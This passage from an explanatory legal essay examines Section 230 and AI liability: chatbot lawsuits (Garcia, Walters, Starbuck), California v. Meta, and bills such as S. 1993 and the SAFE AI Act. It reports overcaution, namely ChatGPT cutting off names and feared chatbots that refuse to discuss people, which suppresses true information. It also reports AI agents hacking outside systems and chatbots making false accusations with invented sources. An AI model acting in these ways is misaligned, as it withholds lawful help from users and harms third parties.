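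A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University may test Section 230 more directly. The family of one of the men killed alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Their complaint, as News4JAX (2026) describes it, anticipates a Section 230 defence and argues that OpenAI created and trained the model and runs it as an active conversational product, not a passive platform. OpenAI has moved to dismiss. Its position, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, is that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting. The victim's widow has replied that OpenAI cannot hide behind the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Neither Law360 summary mentions Section 230.

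Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California federal judge refused to pause a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, or to move it to Texas. The decision doesn't settle whether xAI counts as the creator of the images under Section 230.

### *Garcia*: is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI for about ten months and, according to the complaint, had become addicted to it and believed he was in love with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. The founders had worked on an earlier chatbot at Google, which later licensed Character.AI's technology.

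In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design, such as a lack of age checks, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. A plaintiff might use the same distinction against Section 230, by arguing that a claim about missing age checks does not treat the company as a publisher. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is strongest when the alleged defect is that the chatbot writes harmful things. It is weaker for age checks, which a company can add without changing the chatbot's answers, though Goldman argues that the First Amendment doesn't let the government require them.

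On the First Amendment, Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", leaving the question open for later in the case. According to Goldman, the defendants had relied on their users' right to receive speech and avoided claiming to be the speakers themselves. Goldman thinks that words strung together are obviously speech and that the real question is whose speech they are. But he also sees why a company might not want to answer, since it may later need to deny being the publisher in a defamation case. A company has a similar reason to avoid the question under Section 230, because if it called the output its own protected expression, it would find it hard to argue later that someone else had provided it.

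Conway also held that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a component part and for allegedly aiding and abetting. If other courts follow this ruling, a developer could be liable for harm done by another company's chatbot built on its model. Goldman thinks this would discourage developers from letting others build on their models.

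No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Brown reports that the case settled in early 2026, along with similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The case shows that a plaintiff can get past a motion to dismiss, but causation would probably have been hard to prove at trial. The defendants could have pointed to other possible causes of his suicide, and they might have had evidence of safety measures that Conway could not consider when ruling on the motion to dismiss.

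### Two defamation suits with different results

In *Walters*, a Georgia court gave OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025, ending the case after the parties had exchanged evidence but before trial. The only person known to have received the false statement was a journalist, who did not believe it. The court held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

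Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes made things up. The court required evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false, and Walters had none. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. Any one of these problems can defeat a libel claim, so OpenAI did not need immunity to win.

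*Starbuck v. Google* has gone better for the plaintiff so far. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI products falsely accused him of sexual assault, stalking and taking part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, among other things. His complaint lists 22 such outputs from August to October 2025, and he alleges that the products also made up their sources. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the court denied Google's motion to dismiss in full on 24 July 2026.

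Starbuck accepts, at least for this motion, that he is a public figure. He must therefore prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. (A private person usually needs to prove only negligence.) He must show by clear and convincing evidence that the people at Google responsible for the publication had that state of mind.

The most important difference from *Walters* is that Starbuck says he warned Google. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 about an earlier chatbot, Bard, and Google's lawyers received two letters from him in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. If those letters identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected them, Starbuck would have the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. Adams had not seen the letters but thought this was possible. In Delaware, a complaint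 needs only to describe a possible case, while federal courts require a plausible one. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a conversation with Volokh, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive.

Some of Starbuck's other allegations look much weaker. He relies on one answer in which Google's AI supposedly said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and another in which it said it had a "deliberate, engineered bias". Google objected that Starbuck can't rely on these answers while accusing the chatbot of constantly making things up. Adams declined to reject the answers before discovery, but Starbuck will need better evidence at trial that other people saw the 22 outputs.

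UTS (2026) reports a preliminary ruling from Germany, where Section 230 does not apply. A Munich court held Google directly responsible for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, and temporarily barred it from repeating the claims.

### *California v. Meta* and the cost of a defence

Section 230 has been valuable to websites partly because it often ends a case before discovery, the expensive stage in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A company that loses its motion to dismiss must go through discovery unless it can appeal immediately. Three Ninth Circuit judges held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (10 August 2026) that a company usually cannot appeal at that point.

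The case comes from thousands of lawsuits alleging that social media platforms are addictive and harm young people. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, and Meta appealed the part it lost. Federal courts normally allow an appeal only after a final judgment. A narrow exception, the collateral order doctrine, covers rulings that conclusively settle an important question separate from the merits and that an appeal after judgment could not effectively correct.

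Meta argued that it came within the exception because Section 230 protects it from being sued at all. It relied on § 230(e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under state laws inconsistent with the section. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen read this as a rule about which state laws Section 230 overrides. She wrote that Congress is unequivocal when it grants immunity from suit, as in an antitrust provision that mentions a right not to bear the burden of discovery and trial. The Ninth Circuit therefore treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, which a court can still uphold after a trial. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

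In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticises the decision. EFF fears that small services will delete lawful posts because they cannot afford years of litigation. It cites a passage in *Roommates.com* about protecting websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". Nguyen cited the case several times but did not discuss that passage. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, instead warns that a defendant could make a case longer and more expensive by appealing against each ruling along the way.

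The decision still allows a company to win early dismissal, as Meta did in *Suddeth*, when the complaint itself shows that someone else provided the content. A trial judge can also permit an immediate appeal, although the judge in the social media cases had refused Meta's earlier request for one.

AI companies may find it harder than websites do to get lawsuits dismissed early. It is usually clear who wrote a libelous post on a message board, but a court may need the prompt, the retrieved pages and the company's records to determine where the words in a chatbot's answer came from. A similar factual dispute allowed *Bouck* to proceed in March. Under *California v. Meta*, a company that is denied early dismissal will generally have to go through discovery before it can appeal.

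Litigation can also make internal records public. OpenAI faces lawsuits in California over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It wanted to keep ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack confidential, but in December 2026 a federal judge ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

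## Bills on AI immunity and the effect of liability on developers

Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects AI outputs by amending the law. Senators Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) tried this in June 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), but the bill failed. More recent bills address how far AI developers should be liable for harm their systems cause. Liability matters for safety because developers who expect to pay for harm may build their systems differently, though not always better.

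### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, by Adam Thierer and Shoshana Weissmann, quotes the bill's main clause, which would have removed an online service's immunity whenever "the conduct underlying the claim or charge involves the use or provision of" generative AI by that service. The clause would have applied to civil suits and criminal charges under both state and federal law. According to the text reprinted by Above the Law, the bill defined generative AI as any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. A system with that capability would therefore count even if it had generated nothing in the case at hand.

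The sponsors explained their reasons in a release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023). They worried about deepfakes, realistic false images that can ruin the lives of the people shown. Hawley said Congress should not repeat the mistakes it made with Big Tech, and Blumenthal wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their business decisions "without any Section 230 legal shield".

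Above the Law asked why anyone would need this bill if Section 230 didn't already protect AI companies. Henderson and colleagues also took its introduction as a sign that courts might grant immunity. But the sponsors said they wanted to "clarify" the law, and a 2023 bill is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1996.

Hawley asked the Senate in December 2023 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

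### How much "involves" would cover

Suppose a user of a social network writes in Spanish that Ann Cole stole money from the school, and the network's AI translates the post accurately into English. The network should keep its immunity under the material contribution test, because the user supplied the whole accusation. But S. 1993 would probably remove immunity for the English version, because publishing the translation involved generative AI.

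Moderation is a harder case because "involves" could be read either way. If an AI tool checks the post and leaves it up, Cole could argue that keeping the post online "involves" the tool. The network could reply that she is suing over the user's words, to which the tool added nothing.

Ten organisations, from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, objected to this breadth in a December 2023 letter to Senate leaders. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank that signed the letter, published it. The signatories noted that OpenAI had used GPT-4 to help revise its moderation policies. They argued that because GPT-4 can write new text, a service that used it only to flag posts might lose its immunity for moderation decisions. They also warned that a network could become liable for all its users' posts just by offering predictive text,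 which would amount to repealing Section 230.

That last warning seems exaggerated. If a user typed a post unaided, the network's predictive text had no part in the conduct behind the claim. But the network may not be able to prove this early in a case, since users can copy text from one tool to another. The signatories expected plaintiffs to allege that AI was somehow involved, get past a motion to dismiss, and press for a settlement.

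They also objected that the bill removed immunity from services but not from users. In their example, someone manipulates ChatGPT into producing a libel and reposts it, and only OpenAI faces a lawsuit. That outcome is unlikely because the user would be at least partly responsible for creating the libel. The objection is stronger when someone innocently reposts a chatbot's answer.

Their concern about state law is more serious. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws. The signatories pointed to a 2023 Texas bill that would have made online services liable for letting residents see information that helps them get an abortion. Under S. 1993, a state could have enforced such a law against services that used generative AI, unless the First Amendment prevented it.

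Thierer and Weissmann went further and predicted that AI companies "could not operate at all" under the bill, because users will always find ways around safeguards. They imagined a user who asks a chatbot for a lie about the actor Tony Danza and publishes it. However, a company without immunity is not automatically liable, as OpenAI showed by winning *Walters*. AI companies have also kept releasing chatbots since 2023 without knowing whether Section 230 protects them.

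The sponsors' release came out six months before the letter and doesn't address the letter's objections. Their arguments about deepfakes justify removing immunity when a company's AI makes the harmful material, but not when it accurately translates something. A narrower bill could have removed immunity only when generative AI created or materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

### Why liability might make AI safer

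The case for liability is that developers have more reason to prevent harm if they have to pay for it. Suppose that spending $1 million on better fact-checking would prevent ten false accusations a year, each causing $200,000 in damage. The spending is worthwhile because it prevents $2 million in harm. A developer that had to compensate every victim would save that $2 million, while one with immunity would save nothing in damages. But if only one victim in five sued and won, a liable developer would save just $400,000 and might find it cheaper to leave the problem alone.

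Perault agreed that liability would push engineers to make harmful outputs less likely. Senators from both parties made a similar argument at a September 2026 hearing on AI agents that hack computer systems, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

For defamation, removing Section 230 immunity may not be enough to make developers improve their models' accuracy. Henderson and colleagues think AI companies will rarely have to pay for false statements, at least about public figures, because the plaintiff must prove what the company knew or intended. A developer might even avoid investigating its model's errors so that nobody can show it knew about them. It might also add more warnings instead of reducing those errors. The warnings could help it avoid liability, since the *Walters* court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings.

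### Products that do less

A developer can also reduce its legal risk by offering less. Perault predicted that companies would leave language models out of some products, limit what other products could do, admit only vetted users or withdraw from some states. These restrictions would block lawful speech along with unlawful speech. Axios' *Bipartisan bill denies Section 230 protection for AI* reported similar fears among legal experts when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill.

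Henderson and colleagues worried that developers would build chatbots that say only nice things about people or refuse to discuss them. Such a chatbot would be useless for teaching much of history, and it could hide true information about a sexual predator.

Perault also expected large companies to gain an advantage, because startups cannot afford the same legal costs. Above the Law gave the example of a lawsuit over a search summary. Google might eventually win, but without immunity it might first have to go through discovery, which it can afford more easily than a startup can. An advantage for large companies seems plausible, especially now that *California v. Meta* has made it harder to appeal before trial.

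A developer whose system sticks closely to particular sources has a better claim to Section 230 immunity, but Henderson and colleagues point out that it has a weaker claim to fair use, the copyright defence that many AI companies rely on. A developer that changes its design to avoid libel suits may therefore expose itself to copyright suits.

### Have lawsuits changed AI products?

There is some evidence that concern about liability has already led developers to restrict their models. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would stop in the middle of an answer rather than print certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The choice of names suggests that OpenAI was responding to complaints. The result was close to what Henderson and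 colleagues had feared, because blocking a name to stop a false accusation also blocks true statements about that person and anyone else with the same name.

Changes to protect children look more useful. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents in *Raine* sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November, about a year after Megan Garcia sued. The lawsuits probably contributed, but both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so it's hard to say how much.

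Developers also fix errors without a court order. Henderson and colleagues found that ChatGPT made its false claim about Lemley when it ran on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4. Customers want accurate answers, so developers have a reason to improve their models even if they have immunity. Perault's prediction about startups is harder to check because nobody can list the products that companies decided not to build.

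### The human feedback problem

Developers can make a base model safer by hiring people to write better answers or choose the better of two, and then training the model to produce more like them. The model might learn, for example, to output "I know of no accusation against Ann Cole."

Henderson and colleagues noted that paying contractors to write examples and refine a model's messages could weaken the developer's claim to immunity in court, because the outputs then look more like the company's own speech. Ratings that ordinary users give without the company's direction may count as third-party content, but users can abuse them, so company-written feedback is technically safer. In 2016, for example, users manipulated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into producing large amounts of harmful speech.

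An AI developer could then end up like Prodigy, worse off in court because it had tried to clean up its service.

If courts treat everything a chatbot composes as the company's own content, the company has no Section 230 immunity for it, whether or not it trained the model with human feedback. The feedback matters more for a system that mostly quotes or summarises web pages, because its developer has a reasonable claim to immunity. Even then, the material contribution test should help the developer, because feedback that teaches a model to avoid false accusations doesn't contribute to any it still makes.

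Feedback could also count against a company in the defamation case itself. Henderson and colleagues worry that a court might find a company at fault if its employees had intervened in a model's behaviour, but not if it had set up no way for anyone to intervene.

### Temporary immunity or a design standard

Perault considered two simple amendments to Section 230. Congress could delete "in part" from the definition of an information content provider, or state that a language model is not an information content provider when it answers a query. Perault thought the first would protect technology companies too broadly and the second would give AI developers too little reason to prevent illegal outputs.

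Perault preferred a separate law that would give developers of language models narrow immunity for two years. Developers would still be liable in some cases, such as when they were actively involved in federal crimes. The law would help them share data with researchers, and publicly funded committees would study the models' effects and recommend permanent rules. Perault later worked for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and could benefit from such immunity.

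But people harmed during the two years might get nothing. If Congress had passed the law in early 2023, it would have covered February 2024, when Sewell Setzer died, and might have blocked his mother's suit, depending on its exceptions. The delay would be easier to justify if researchers learned enough from it to write a better law, but Congress might renew the immunity instead.

Henderson and colleagues would instead judge the design of the system, whatever the AI or its developer intended. Their proposal includes a safe harbour, under which a developer would be liable for false speech only if it had not followed recognised best practices for reducing the risk. Those practices might include human feedback, limits on what a model says about sensitive subjects, and a procedure for correcting persistent errors once someone reports them.

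Under this approach, Cole could recover damages for the invented embezzlement charge only if the developer had skipped a standard safeguard, but she would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew. Someone would have to keep the list of safeguards up to date, or companies could comply by following old practices after better ones became available. Congress may not be able to remove the actual malice rule for public figures, because it comes from the First Amendment. Henderson and colleagues think the reasons for that rule apply less to AI, but the courts would have to agree.

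For the human feedback problem, they turn to Section 230(c)(2), which protects services that act in good faith to restrict access to objectionable material, even if no one else created that material. They would read it broadly, so that developers don't become liable just because they tried to remove false speech. S. 1993 would have left this provision in place.

This reading removes a penalty for trying to help, but it would not excuse the embezzlement charge itself. It is also uncertain, because training a model to write different answers is not obviously the same as restricting access to something, and Henderson and colleagues doubt that courts would protect messages the company had written by hand. Good faith is hard to establish without discovery, so the provision might not end many cases early.

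### Congress in late 2026

Congress has since turned to product liability and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but a company might still invoke Section 230 as a defense if the alleged defect was that the chatbot repeated someone else's words.

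After AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for such incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the plan as making companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for developers, under which a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

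If an agent breaks into a hospital's network even though its developer took every standard precaution, strict liability would make the developer pay, giving it a reason to look for better precautions. Under Hawley's approach, the developer probably wouldn't have to pay, because it was not reckless. Henderson and colleagues rejected strict liability for false speech because they thought it could shut down the industry. Strict liability seems easier to justify when an agent hacks a stranger, since the victim never chose to use the product and there is less risk of suppressing lawful speech.

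Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act, whose draft text came out on 2 December, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, also proposed civil penalties and said that states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). By contrast, a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI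 companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

These proposals might do little for someone like Cole, because a false accusation in a chatbot's answer is less clearly an "action" against a third party than hacking a hospital's network is. Section 230 hardly matters in the hacking case, since the hospital would not be suing over published information. Congress could pass a law on rogue agents without settling who counts as the author of an AI output.

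The Trump administration has said it prefers existing liability law to new rules. But existing law doesn't make clear how to divide responsibility between developers and users, according to legal experts cited in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.
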